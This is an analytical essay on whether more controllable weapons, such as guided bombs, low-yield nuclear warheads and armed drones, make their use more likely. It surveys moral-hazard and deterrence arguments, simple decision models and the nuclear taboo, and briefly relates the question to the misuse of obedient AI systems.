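# Historical cases where greater weapon controllability made use more likely

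## What it means to control a weapon

A weapon is controllable to the extent that its user can determine where it strikes, how much damage it does, whether it works, and who can fire it. Since the Second World War, engineers have made weapons much more controllable by adding satellite guidance to bombs, building nuclear weapons with adjustable explosive power, and fitting coded locks to them. They wanted to hit the target, spare what was next to it, and keep the weapon out of the wrong hands. Critics suspect that greater control also makes people readier to use weapons, because a leader who would never order a crude, indiscriminate attack might order a precise one.

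Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers ask the same question, because much AI safety work aims to make systems do what their users want. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that such work guards against an AI that pursues its own goals, but that many current techniques plausibly make it easier for people to use an obedient AI to cause a catastrophe. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, the physicist Nielsen (2023) compares these techniques to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off, since nobody would build bombs that went off at random.

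### Four kinds of control

Accuracy is control over where a weapon lands. The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), for example, is a tail kit that turns a free-fall bomb into one that steers itself to chosen coordinates.

Controlling the size of a weapon's effect means controlling how much it destroys. Users can set the yield (explosive energy) of the B61-12, an American nuclear bomb, between 0.3 and 50 kilotons of TNT, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *B61 Thermonuclear Bomb*. The Department of Defense's *Glossary* sorts nuclear yields into five bands, from "very low" to "very high", and the B61-12 covers the lowest three.

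Reliability is the chance that a weapon works as designed when someone uses it. During tests in 1998 and 1999, American crews dropped more than 450 JDAMs and recorded a reliability of 95 percent.

Authority over firing is control over who can set the weapon off. For example, a permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code.

A weapon's accuracy, explosive power and protection against unauthorized use can change separately. Adding a JDAM guidance kit to an unguided bomb improves its accuracy without changing the explosive. The kit fits bombs of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 pounds, so an air force can also choose a smaller explosion and keep the same guidance. A permissive action link (PAL), which is designed to prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, does not affect the weapon's accuracy.

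Some kinds of control also conflict with each other. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the official American handbook on nuclear weapons, describes the "always/never rule": a nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use, and must never detonate otherwise. The first requirement calls for reliability, and the second for locks and protection against accidents. Under American design rules, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation before anyone sends the enabling signals must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in a credible accident. These safety measures reduce performance. For instance, explosives that resist shock and fire are heavier than ordinary ones, and some weapons cannot carry them.

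Authority over firing is also complicated because a weapon has more than one possible user. Better aim helps whoever pulls the trigger, but a lock takes control from the soldier who holds the weapon and gives it to the person who holds the code. A government can also move authority down the chain of command. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that states which let lower-level commanders fire nuclear weapons early in a crisis make nuclear use more likely, even if neither side crosses an established red line. Such a policy gives commanders more control over their weapons and the head of government less. Any claim that "more control" leads to more use therefore has to specify who has that control.

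### Measuring accuracy

The standard measure of a weapon's accuracy is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the aim point within which half of the shots land. Planners use it to work out the probable damage to a target, according to the Department of Defense's *circular error probable* entry.

The U.S. Air Force's *Joint Direct Attack Munition GBU-31/32/38* fact sheet lists the JDAM's circular error probable (CEP) as 5 metres or less when it receives satellite signals, and 30 metres or less when an enemy denies those signals. If crews drop 100 of these bombs at the same point, about 50 land within 5 metres of it with the signals, and about 50 within 30 metres without them.

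That sounds like a sixfold improvement, but for the person planning the attack it is much larger. Suppose the misses scatter around the aim point in the usual bell-shaped way, equally in every direction. The share of bombs that land within a distance *r* is then

1 − 2^(−(r/CEP)²).

If only a hit within 10 metres will destroy a target, a single bomb with a circular error probable (CEP, the radius within which half of bombs land) of 5 metres has a 94 percent chance of destroying it. With a CEP of 30 metres, the chance falls to about 7 percent. Reaching 94 percent again would take 36 bombs, because the number needed grows with the square of the CEP. About 18 of those would land more than 30 metres from the aim point, where they could hit other things.

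CEP leaves out two things that matter for civilians. It sets no limit on how far the less accurate half of the shots may land from the aim point. It also does not measure whether the aim point is the right place. A crew with bad intelligence can hit exactly where it aims and destroy the wrong building.

### Threshold and escalation

The threshold for use is how much must be at stake before a leader chooses to use a given weapon. A missile that a leader would fire over a border skirmish has a lower threshold than one the leader would fire only over an invasion. Researchers cannot observe thresholds directly, so they infer them from what leaders do, or from what people choose in surveys and wargames.

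A lower threshold for attacking is not the same as a greater number of attacks. In a footnote to *Drones and the Threshold for Waging War*, the philosopher Di Nucci notes that making war easier to wage may make it more likely, but that other factors can intervene. A country that buys guided bombs in a decade without crises may have a lower threshold and still attack nobody. Another may attack more often because it faces more provocations, even though its threshold hasn't changed. Counts of attacks are therefore evidence about thresholds only if we know roughly how many occasions for attack there were.

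Escalation is an increase in the intensity or geographical scope of a conflict. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 monograph from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, adds the condition that the increase must cross a line that at least one participant considers significant, such as an attack on the homeland or the use of a prohibited weapon. The monograph calls these lines thresholds too, but they are different from the threshold for use, which is the level of stakes at which a leader would decide to fire.

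The same monograph distinguishes escalation that a combatant intends, escalation that occurs because an enemy reads more into an act than the combatant meant, and accidental escalation, as when a pilot bombs the wrong target. Accuracy helps prevent accidents much more than misreading, since an enemy may see even a perfectly placed bomb as the start of a larger attack.

More frequent attacks need not bring more escalation. Lin-Greenberg (2018) argues in *Wargame of Drones* that replacing crewed aircraft with drones leads states to use force more often but also helps limit escalation in a crisis. Whether or not the argument is right, the two claims are compatible, and asking only whether drones are "destabilising" would hide the difference between them.

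### What tends to come along with control

Besides offering more control, new weapons often cost little and keep the attacker's own forces safe. Both advantages could make a leader more willing to attack, and people tend to conflate them with precision in public debate. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, describes critics as worried that states will be able to "strike more precisely at lower cost", a worry about both precision and price. The United Nations experts it quotes object to drones for a third reason, that they make it easier to kill "without risk to a state's forces".

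An armed drone combines all three, since it can strike precisely, has no crew aboard to lose, and usually costs less than a crewed aircraft. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* discusses a 2025 book by Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist who also commands a US Air Force reserve squadron. In the article, he argues that drones widen the range of situations in which leaders will use force, and most of his explanation concerns the missing crew. His best illustration is from 1960, when the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane and captured its pilot, Gary Powers, and a summit between the two countries' leaders fell through. Lin-Greenberg thinks the summit would very likely have gone ahead if the aircraft had been a drone. Because a spy plane strikes nothing, the difference would have come from the absence of a captured pilot rather than from precision.

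The JDAM guidance kit makes a bomb precise and cost about $22,000 in 2007 dollars, but the first crews to use it in combat still had to fly over the enemy. They flew B-2 bombers on 30-hour round trips from Missouri during NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia.

A rise in drone strikes therefore does not by itself show that precision caused it. Di Nucci makes a similar argument about casualties. Drones may reduce the attacker's casualties and may also make war more likely, without making war more likely *because* they reduce casualties. He suspects that politics matters more, since host governments accept drones more easily than ground troops, journalists find drone operations harder to report on, and drone operations escape some of the procedures and law that govern other operations. His evidence for this is slight. It rests heavily on a speech President Obama gave in May 2013, and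 Di Nucci himself allows that a president's public reasons may not be the real ones. But the logical point needs no evidence, and it applies equally to precision.

Separating these advantages requires cases in which one changed and the others did not. Guided and unguided bombs dropped from the same kind of aircraft come closest, but accuracy also affects price and risk. If one guided bomb replaces 36 unguided ones, the attacker buys fewer bombs and sends fewer crews into danger.

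### What counts as more use

"Use" also has several meanings, and a weapon can become more common in one sense and not in another.

In the plainest sense, a weapon's use becomes more likely when there are more attacks in total. A switch from one weapon to another can look like such an increase. Suppose an air force carries out 100 strikes a year with crewed aircraft and then acquires drones. If it carries out 60 drone strikes and 40 crewed strikes the next year, the total has not changed. If it carries out 60 drone strikes and 100 crewed strikes, the total has risen to 160. The count of drone strikes is the same in both cases. Kreps, a political scientist who studies drones, raised this problem in a lecture about American strikes away from recognised battlefields since September 2001. There had been more than 500 of them, and she asked on a slide whether the alternative was 500 special-forces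 raids or 500 strikes by crewed F-16s. She thought drones had lowered the threshold for using force, but the number of strikes alone could not establish this, since that depends on how many of those raids and crewed strikes would have taken place.

Counting wars instead of strikes makes the measurement worse. As Di Nucci observes, much of the violence that drones allow, such as the killing of selected individuals, does not count as war in the traditional sense. The number of wars could therefore stay flat while the killing increased.

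A government can also deploy a weapon closer to combat without firing it. The United States keeps B61 bombs at air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the US Navy received a small number of low-yield W76-2 warheads for its submarine-launched missiles in fiscal year 2020. Such deployments change what a leader could do at short notice and how an accident or theft might happen.

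Leaders can also use a weapon by threatening with it. Stanford FSI's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds* reports political scientist Amy Zegart's argument that armed drones make a threat to "stay the course" more believable, because a state can keep up a long campaign with them. She was referring to the next generation of uncrewed fighter jets, not the drones then in service. If such threats work, leaders might make them more readily but carry out fewer attacks.

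No state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so counting attacks can't show whether accurate, low-yield designs have made anyone more willing to use them. Researchers have to study deployments, threats and plans instead, or give people hypothetical choices in experiments.

A weapon that is more controllable in any of these senses can do more or less total harm, depending on how often it is used and how much damage each attack does. If the number of attacks doubles, total damage falls by a third when each attack does a third as much damage as before, but rises by a third when each does two thirds as much.

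### Three views

Writers on the subject hold roughly three views. Some hold that control reduces the drawbacks of attacking, such as blame and unwanted destruction, so leaders attack where they would once have held back. Others hold that control deters, because an enemy who believes a threat could be carried out will avoid the conflict that would trigger it. In the third view, which *Dangerous Thresholds* expresses as "weapons do not escalate; rather, people escalate with weapons", political aims and circumstances decide when states use force, and the qualities of the weapon matter much less.

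## The view that controllable weapons are used more

Critics of armed drones have made most of the recent arguments that better weapons tempt leaders to attack. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) describes the "threshold objection" that drones make attacking politically or psychologically easier, so attacks become more common and may do more harm over time. *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies* (2020) raises the same worry about other military technologies, which can make the use of force more likely "even while reducing individual risk".

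### Drones as a moral hazard

Kreps and the philosopher John Kaag made the best-known version of the objection when they called drones a moral hazard. The term comes from insurance. People with insured houses may be less careful about locking them, because the insurer pays for burglaries and can't check whether the doors are locked.

In a passage quoted in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018), Kaag and Kreps write that a government sending soldiers or agents to kill an enemy abroad used to risk their lives, and public anger if they were killed or captured. Even a successful operation could bring retaliation. Drones let some governments avoid most of these risks, and Kaag and Kreps write that such killings had never "cost so very little to use". People who live near the target are still in danger. Kaag and Kreps therefore expect officials and voters to become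 more willing to start wars that endanger foreigners, including wars that are unlikely to succeed.

Walsh and Schulzke reason that moral hazard should show most clearly in wars of choice, where a government could have negotiated or done nothing, because a country under invasion will fight with whatever weapons it has. They note that critics had mostly borrowed the moral hazard argument from other fields without testing it on drones. Their survey experiments found no such effect among Americans.

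Enemark, who writes on the ethics of drones, objects that they make war "a one-sided encounter with risk", whereas combatants have traditionally endangered each other. In *Moralities of Drone Violence*, Enemark (2023) adds that some political leaders find fighting by remote control "powerfully attractive". His opening example is the killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani near Baghdad's airport in January 2020. The drone's operators never left the United States, and no state had previously used an armed drone against another state's high official on a third state's territory. The case shows that drones allow a state to kill in this way, but not that President Trump would have spared Soleimani without them.

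Moral hazard in the strict sense requires someone else to bear the consequences. That fits an uncrewed aircraft better than an accurate bomb, which also reduces the danger to people near the target. The Peltzman effect, named after the economist Sam Peltzman, who studied car safety rules, is a closer parallel for accuracy. Drivers with better brakes and seat belts may drive more boldly and lose some or all of the added safety. Similarly, a leader with accurate bombs may order strikes that would have seemed reckless before.

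### Why a leader might attack more often

The simplest reason is that an accurate, reliable weapon is less likely to fail. A strike that will probably work can be worth ordering even when the stakes are too low to justify one that might well fail.

Losing a drone also has less serious consequences than losing a crewed aircraft. Singer (2012), in *Do Drones Undermine Democracy?*, recalls that when Libyan government forces shot down an uncrewed American Navy helicopter, a Fire Scout, in June 2011, the story did not make the next day's newspapers. Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Remote Controlled Restraint*, compares two cases from 2015. Russia ignored the loss of a drone that Turkey shot down in October, but when Turkey shot down a crewed jet a month later and the pilot died, Russia launched airstrikes on a Turkish supply convoy and announced sanctions. The Air Force historian Daniel Haulman said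 "More willing to lose is more willing to use," according to an essay in Providence (2016), a magazine about Christianity and American foreign policy.

Leaders may also hold back because they fear killing bystanders, a fear that precise weapons reduce. Walsh and Schulzke point out that civilian deaths, like military ones, can make politicians at home and abroad less willing to support a conflict. A drone's crew can watch a target for hours and fire when nobody else is near. The retired general James Cartwright has made a related argument about smaller, more accurate nuclear weapons. However, Walsh and Schulzke also cite the scholar Beier's view that precise weapons raise public expectations, so people stop tolerating deaths they once accepted as unavoidable. Each civilian death might then do a leader more political harm, even as the number of deaths falls.

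Precision also makes an attack easier to justify. The laws of war require armed forces to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain. Kreps and Kaag's *The Use of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Contemporary Conflict* (2012) observes that American spokespeople often cite the precision of drones as a reason why strikes comply with the law. But an accurate strike can still hit someone who is not a lawful target. According to Technology and Society's *Book Review* (2018) of Kaag and Kreps's *Drone Warfare*, the book argues forcefully that accuracy cannot replace human judgement about whom to attack. Precision could therefore make a government's strikes easier to defend in public even if the government chooses its targets no better.

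A leader who puts no troops at risk may also need less public consent. The review traces this concern to Immanuel Kant, who argued in his essay on perpetual peace that leaders who answer to their citizens should be wary of war because it takes citizens' lives and money. If few soldiers die, voters have little reason to follow the war. Legislators also have little reason to intervene, since they would take the blame for a terrorist attack if they had voted against strikes but get little credit if no attack came.

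Singer thinks drones have already had this effect. He describes them as a technology that "removes the last political barriers to war", though he supports most of the strikes themselves. By early 2012 the United States had carried out more than 300 drone strikes in Pakistan, and Congress had never voted on the campaign. By contrast, when President Obama sent commandos into Pakistan for 40 minutes to raid Osama bin Laden's compound, one of his advisers called it the "gutsiest call" of any recent president.

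Singer's other example is Libya, where American drones carried out at least 146 strikes in 2011. The Vietnam-era War Powers Resolution requires a president to get authorisation from Congress for military operations that last more than 60 days. The White House argued that it did not need authorisation because the operation involved no American ground troops and no serious threat of American casualties. In the same week as the 145th strike, the president notified Congress that he had sent 100 soldiers to advise Ugandan forces, with orders not to fight.

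The comparison supports only part of Singer's conclusion. He says that using uncrewed aircraft was critical both to starting the operation without Congress and to continuing it. But by his own account, the United States had already bombed Libya before it handed combat operations to its allies in late March, and it did not deploy drones until April 23. Libya is therefore better evidence that drones help a president keep fighting than that they help one start. A reply to this kind of argument, published by the American think tank CNAS (2012), held that the Navy's "small wars" had done far more than drones to weaken political barriers.

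Finally, a controllable weapon suits more situations. Bombers are little use against one man in a crowded town, and an invasion would be disproportionate, but armed drones give a leader a way to act against him. *Is there a right to use military force* refers to the psychologist Abraham Maslow's remark that to someone whose only tool is a hammer, every problem looks like a nail. Lin-Greenberg, quoted by MIT News, writes that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", meaning military steps leaders can take in a crisis without going to war.

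The British Ministry of Defence went further in a 2011 study of unmanned aircraft. According to *License to Kill*, David Cortright's essay in Cato Unbound, the study considered strikes in Pakistan and Yemen that crewed aircraft or commandos could have carried out at greater risk. It concluded that the attacks happened only because drones were available, and that force on a similar scale was unlikely without them. The ministry had no obvious motive to exaggerate this. Still, nobody could observe what would have happened without the drones, and the ministry's reasoning depended more on the absence of a crew than on accuracy.

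### Fewer large wars, more small attacks

Brunstetter and Braun (2011), in *The Implications of Drones on the Just War Tradition*, think drones could make large wars less likely and small attacks more likely. They start from the principle of last resort, that a government should go to war only after reasonable alternatives have failed. A government that can kill a few terrorists with drones may not need to invade the country where they live, so drones give it another alternative to try before a large war.

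But officials may not apply the same principle to drone strikes. The philosopher Michael Walzer separates "measures short of war", such as no-fly zones and pinpoint strikes, from invasions and large bombing campaigns. Brunstetter and Braun warn that leaders who see a strike as less than war may skip arrest or further surveillance and go straight to killing. In *The moral case for drones* (UC Irvine School of Social Sciences, 2012), Brunstetter fears that drones are becoming "a default strategy to be used almost anywhere". By then, the Obama administration had killed hundreds of terrorist suspects and taken one into custody overseas.

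That ratio has another possible explanation. Cortright suggests that the administration may have preferred killing suspects because detaining and trying them in the United States was so difficult legally and politically. The strikes also may not prevent larger wars, since that depends on the country where they take place. Brunstetter and Braun note that Pakistan's government tacitly consented to American strikes, and that without such consent the strikes could look like acts of war and lead to the wider conflict they were supposed to prevent.

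Brunstetter and Braun add that leaders may expect too much of the technology. Brunstetter and Braun use the term "drone myth" for the belief that advanced drones raise the chance of success while lowering the risk to soldiers and civilians. Leaders who believe it may find just cause for attacks more often, and on weaker grounds. Brunstetter and Braun cite a report that the hunt for Baitullah Mehsud, a Taliban leader in Pakistan, took sixteen missile strikes over fourteen months and killed between 207 and 321 other people.

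### A decision rule

A simple model shows how several of these mechanisms could work together. Suppose a leader attacks if

pB − (1−p)L − C > 0,

where *p* is the chance that the strike works as intended, *B* is the gain if it does, *L* is the loss if it goes wrong, and *C* is a fixed cost that the leader pays either way. The smallest stake worth attacking for is then

B* = (C + (1−p)L)/p.

If *L* is 10 and *C* is 2, the leader needs a stake of at least 10 before attacking with a weapon that works 60 percent of the time. If the weapon works 90 percent of the time, that threshold falls to about 3.3.

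The number of additional attacks depends on how many crises have stakes between those two numbers. If stakes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 5, so that small crises are common and large ones rare, the share of crises in which the leader attacks is e^(−B*/5), which rises from about 14 percent to 51 percent.

Harm to bystanders and trouble with justification belong mostly in *L*. The price of the weapon, the risk to its crew and the effort of winning public consent belong mostly in *C*. Changing each number separately gives these results:

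| Change from the starting case | Smallest stake worth attacking for | Share of crises that lead to attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (p = 0.6, L = 10, C = 2) | 10 | 14% |
| Strike works more often (p = 0.9) | 3.3 | 51% |
| Failure costs half as much (L = 5) | 6.7 | 26% |
| No fixed cost (C = 0) | 6.7 | 26% |
| All three changes | 0.6 | 89% |

The example shows that a modest improvement in a weapon can produce a large increase in attacks, but its numbers are invented, so it is not evidence about whether accuracy matters more than crew safety in real decisions. The result also fits Brunstetter and Braun's expectation about small attacks, because all the additional attacks are over stakes too small to have justified an attack before. When the chance of success rises from 60 to 90 percent, the average stake in the crises that lead to attack falls from 15 to about 8.

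The rule can also show how the drone myth leads to bad decisions. Suppose a leader believes a strike has a 90 percent chance of working when the true chance is 60 percent. Over a stake of 5, the leader expects a net gain of 1.5 and attacks, but the true expected result is a loss of 3.

In the model, the stakes stay the same however easy attacking becomes, but a leader with a convenient weapon might start to care about quarrels that seemed trivial before. Opponents in the model also don't respond to the new weapon. Real ones might hide among civilians, which would lower *p*, or find new ways to retaliate, which would raise *L*, and they might behave more cautiously, so that fewer crises arose. The better weapon would also make no difference if every crisis had a stake above 10 or below 3.

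Not every additional attack is bad, either. 1000-Word Philosophy points out that military force would presumably do good in some cases, such as when it could prevent a genocide. A lower threshold for using force might lead a government to act where it would otherwise have done nothing.

### Cheaper attacks and theories of war

The political scientists Robert Jervis and Stephen Van Evera made a similar argument about war in general. They argued that war is more likely when attacking is easier than defending, because states then have more to gain by striking first and more to fear from waiting. Their theories apply only loosely to precise weapons, because they mainly concern seizing territory, and an accurate missile can help an invader but can also destroy an invading tank column.

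James Fearon's bargaining model is closer to the decision rule, but it also gives the opponent a choice. For example, two states might dispute territory worth 100, each with an even chance of winning a war that would cost it 20. Fighting is then worth 30 to each state, and both would prefer any settlement that gives the first state between 30 and 70. If drones cut the first state's costs to 5, fighting is worth 45 to that state, and the range of acceptable settlements shrinks to between 45 and 70. Walsh and Schulzke apply this reasoning and conclude that armed drones could strengthen a state's incentives to start or prolong conflicts. They note that nuclear weapons may have had the opposite effect by making war enormously costly.

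However, in this model, reducing a state's losses from using force narrows the range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting, but does not eliminate it. Some such settlement exists as long as war would bring losses to either side. The state with the drones may demand more and get it. For a war to start, there must be another problem, such as one side misjudging the other's strength or not trusting it to keep a deal.

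## The views that control deters use or matters less than politics

Several American strategists have argued that a more controllable weapon can lead to fewer attacks, because an opponent who knows that a state has a usable weapon may take care not to provoke that state. They developed the argument mainly for nuclear weapons, which can be so destructive that their owner does not dare to fire them.

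### Threats too large to believe

Self-deterrence means not using one's own weapon because its effects would be too great. It weakens deterrence because a threat works only if the opponent believes it. In *Strategic Forces*, his report to Congress as American defense secretary, Schlesinger (1974) wrote that a retaliatory threat must be large enough to make an attack unattractive, believable, and backed by forces that the opponent can see. A threat to destroy cities is large enough, but in most crises it is hard to believe.

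Suppose the Soviet Union destroys a few American airfields and kills few civilians. If the United States destroyed Soviet cities in reply, the Soviet Union would still have enough missiles to destroy American cities. The president would have to choose between a ruinous reply and none, which Schlesinger called "suicide or surrender", and would therefore hesitate to give the order. Soviet leaders can foresee this, so the threat to their cities does not protect the airfields. The president might actually order a small, accurate strike on a military target, and if Soviet leaders expect one, they may leave the airfields alone.

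### From massive retaliation to low-yield weapons

The argument began as an attack on a policy that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles announced in January 1954. The United States would answer communist aggression at a time and place of its own choosing, with any weapon it had. Critics called this massive retaliation. Paul Nitze, who had recently left his post as the State Department's director of policy planning, wrote a memo against it. According to the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, he pointed out that America's near-monopoly on atomic bombs had not stopped Stalin from approving North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. He compared Dulles to a town that cannot afford police and relies on being able to burn itself down.

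In 1954, Nitze called for stronger conventional forces rather than smaller bombs. Two years later he compared nuclear weapons to chess queens, which may never take a piece but still affect which side can safely advance a pawn. *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) credits him with an early version of the case for using nuclear weapons with special effects, such as a low yield, to protect against Soviet blackmail. Sir Anthony Buzzard and Henry Kissinger made the case more directly. According to American Foreign Relations' *Deterrence Massive retaliation questioned*, Buzzard, a retired British admiral, proposed "graduated deterrence", in which the threat is proportionate to the attack, and Kissinger called in 1957 for more tactical nuclear weapons.

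Schlesinger turned the idea into war plans. He told Congress that even after a devastating surprise attack, the United States could wreck over three quarters of Soviet industry and kill nearly a third of the country's people. He thought this was little comfort to a president facing a limited attack, since "we ourselves find it difficult to believe" that the United States would carry out such a threat. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) traces the problem to the Soviet Union's nuclear build-up. Once the two arsenals were roughly equal, the threat of a huge American strike was believable only as a response to a huge Soviet one. Schlesinger therefore wanted small strikes planned in advance, and favoured high accuracy, low yields and explosions in the air to spare civilians. He also hoped that a limited reply could end a war before either side attacked cities.

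Critics feared that a president would use these options. Schlesinger answered that nothing could reduce civilian deaths from a large nuclear exchange enough to tempt "any sane leader". But a small strike might tempt a leader who would never start a large exchange. Schlesinger also said that the United States was improving its conventional forces to raise the threshold for nuclear use. That is a better answer, although it attributes the higher threshold to conventional forces rather than to the nuclear options.

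*Schlesinger's Limited Nuclear Options*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports a consensus today that Schlesinger strengthened deterrence. But the Soviet Union had not launched a limited nuclear attack before 1974 either, so the fact that it launched none afterwards does not show that his options worked.

Lieber and Press's *The Nukes We Need* (2009) applied the argument to weaker nuclear states. A government losing a conventional war to the United States might use nuclear weapons to force a ceasefire, because its leaders' lives would be at stake. If North Korea struck an American base, destroying Pyongyang would be vastly disproportionate and might provoke further nuclear attacks. Lieber and Press wanted the United States to keep accurate, low-yield weapons that could destroy an enemy's remaining nuclear forces while killing few people. Press told The Dartmouth, a student newspaper, that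 such weapons would give a president "an acceptable retaliatory capability" (*Prof urges US to keep certain nukes*, 2009). Colby's *If You Want Peace, Prepare for Nuclear War* (2018) makes a similar case for deterring Russian or Chinese attacks on American allies.

James Acton, in a reply published by the Carnegie Endowment (2010), objected that an enemy who expects to lose its missiles on the ground will fire more of them at the start. The weapon that makes the American threat believable could therefore make the enemy's first strike larger. Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, concede that many countries could make their forces much harder to destroy, given enough time and motivation. They still think it would be reckless to face a desperate nuclear-armed enemy without such weapons.

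### What a believable threat requires

In a published exchange with critics, Lieber and Press wrote that a president needs "retaliatory options that he might actually use". The best reply from people who think control increases use can start from this sentence. A limited threat deters better only because the leader is more willing to carry it out, so both sides expect the threshold for use to fall. They disagree about whether opponents will then become careful enough that fewer weapons are used.

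In a simple model, how often a defender fires depends on how likely it is to reply to an attack and how much harm the reply would do. Suppose an opponent attacks whenever its gain is greater than *qH*, where *q* is the chance that the defender replies and *H* is the harm the reply would do. If the possible gains follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10, the opponent attacks on a fraction e^(−*qH*/10) of occasions, and the defender fires on a fraction *q*e^(−*qH*/10).

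| Threatened reply | Harm (*H*) | Chance of reply (*q*) | Expected cost to opponent | Opponent attacks | Defender fires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Massive | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 37% | 0.4% |
| Limited | 50 | 60% | 30 | 5% | 3% |
| Very mild | 10 | 90% | 9 | 41% | 37% |

The limited threat prevents most attacks, as Schlesinger hoped, but the defender fires about eight times as often as under the massive threat. Nuclear strikes by both sides together fall from about 37 to about 8 per 100 occasions if the opponent's attacks are nuclear, but rise from 0.4 to 3 if they are conventional. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If the limited reply did 90 units of harm instead of 50, the defender would fire on only 0.3 per 100 occasions, less often than under the massive threat.

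The last row shows a worry that Kissinger raised in 1974, when he was national security adviser. According to a memo quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Too Mild a Nuclear Option?*, he feared that a very mild strike would persuade the enemy to carry on, reply in kind, or both. A nuclear weapon can therefore fail to deter because it is too mild, as well as because it is so destructive that the enemy doubts it would be used. The model also leaves out any escalation after the first reply, which is what many critics fear most.

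### The ethical case for precision

Other writers welcome control because it protects people. The philosopher Bradley Strawser argues that commanders who order someone to pursue a good goal have a duty not to expose that person to lethal danger that does nothing to achieve it. In his view, it is therefore wrong to send a pilot when a drone can do the job as well and as justly as a crewed aircraft. In a passage quoted by 1000-Word Philosophy, he describes drones as continuing "a long historical trajectory" of moving fighters farther from their enemies.

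The principle applies only if the goal is good. An essay in The Brooklyn Rail (2016) observes that the duty to keep soldiers out of danger seems less compelling when they are pursuing an unjust objective.

Precision may also help an army meet its duties to civilians. The laws of war require "all feasible precautions" to spare them, and an essay in Just Security discusses whether this obliges an army to use the more accurate of two weapons. In 1944, a bomb released by a diving fighter-bomber had a circular error probable of at least 305 metres, compared with about 3 metres for the precision weapons of the 1991 Gulf War. The essay nevertheless argues for judging each case separately, partly because a general duty to use accurate weapons could discourage states from developing or buying them.

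In *The Moral Case for High-Tech Weapons* (The New Atlantis, 2017), Merav Ceren defends precise weapons on moral grounds but doubts one of the most striking statistics in their favor. A book on Israeli weapons reported that Israeli forces killed about one civilian per combatant in 2002 and one per thirty by early 2009, and attributed the drop to firing warning shots at a roof before bombing the building. Ceren found that the second figure came from the Israeli military and apparently described 2007, before the practice began. Other estimates put civilians at 25 to 60 percent of the dead in the Gaza war of 2008–09.

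Zack Beauchamp and the philosopher Julian Savulescu accept that drones lower the threshold for using force, but argue that this can be good. Governments often fail to stop massacres abroad because they fear losing their own soldiers. After 18 Americans died in a battle in Mogadishu in October 1993, the United States stayed out of Rwanda the following year while militias and soldiers murdered hundreds of thousands of people. A government that could intervene without risking its troops might attempt more rescues. The Hoover Institution essay extends the argument to threats from hostile states and terrorists, and calls defenders of international order "too hesitant" to act.

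A lower threshold for using force, however, helps every government, whatever its purpose. In one of the survey experiments in Walsh and Schulzke's 2015 monograph for the US Army War College, drones slightly raised Americans' support for force in all four kinds of mission tested, only one of which was humanitarian intervention. The Hoover essay also suggests using precise weapons against targets that states have usually left alone, such as Iran's banks or stock market. This treats greater precision as a reason to attack more things, much as critics expect.

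Strawser's principle does not resolve the question either, because it concerns how commanders should pursue a goal that someone has already chosen, and critics worry that drones change which goals leaders choose. Strawser replies that the duty to protect soldiers now is clear, whereas predictions about future unjust wars are uncertain. That is a fair reason to use drones in a just war already under way, but a weaker reason to build a large fleet of them in peacetime.

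### Political aims and the choice of weapon

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *Weapons Don't Make War* (1993) that states fight for political purposes, and that the same weapon can serve an aggressor or a defender depending on the policy behind it. The Korean War fits this view. North Korea invaded despite the American atomic arsenal, and the United States then fought for three years without using it. Each government's judgement of its interests and of what its rivals would do changed, while the bomb stayed the same.

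Leaders also tend to choose weapons to suit conflicts they have already decided on. In Libya in 2011, American forces began bombing about a month before they deployed armed drones. If that order is typical, drones will be used in many attacks that their availability did not cause. A government that expects to fight insurgents will buy drones to do so. States with armed drones would then carry out more strikes than states without them, even if owning drones had not changed any leader's mind about using force.

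Research on public opinion gives this view some support. Walsh and Schulzke found that a mission's purpose considerably affected support for war, while the effect of using drones was about as large as the difference in support between men and women. According to an article in Small Wars Journal, many public objections to drones are really objections to war in general or to a particular conflict. For example, someone who opposes American policy in Pakistan may blame drones for it.

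Those who think control increases use can accept most of this but reply that leaders choose their goals knowing what weapons they have. Politics would then explain the quarrel, and the weapon would help explain why a president acted on it instead of living with it. Gray's title is also about the causes of war, whereas many drone strikes are separate decisions within a long campaign. Politics could fully explain why the campaign began, while the number of strikes could still depend on how easy each one is.

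### The nuclear taboo

Norms may also determine whether leaders use a weapon. The nuclear taboo is the widely held norm that no state may use nuclear weapons, whatever the military advantage. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, whose account of the taboo is the best known, argues that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain why the United States did not use them in Korea, in Vietnam or in the Gulf War of 1991, when its enemies had no nuclear weapons. In her account, the taboo deters leaders because breaking it would bring political condemnation at home and abroad. It also affects which options they consider, since a government that thinks of itself as civilised may never treat a nuclear strike as an ordinary military choice.

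Leaders can feel constrained by the taboo on atomic weapons without approving of it. At a National Security Council meeting in March 1953, President Eisenhower and Dulles agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo, but they did not manage to.

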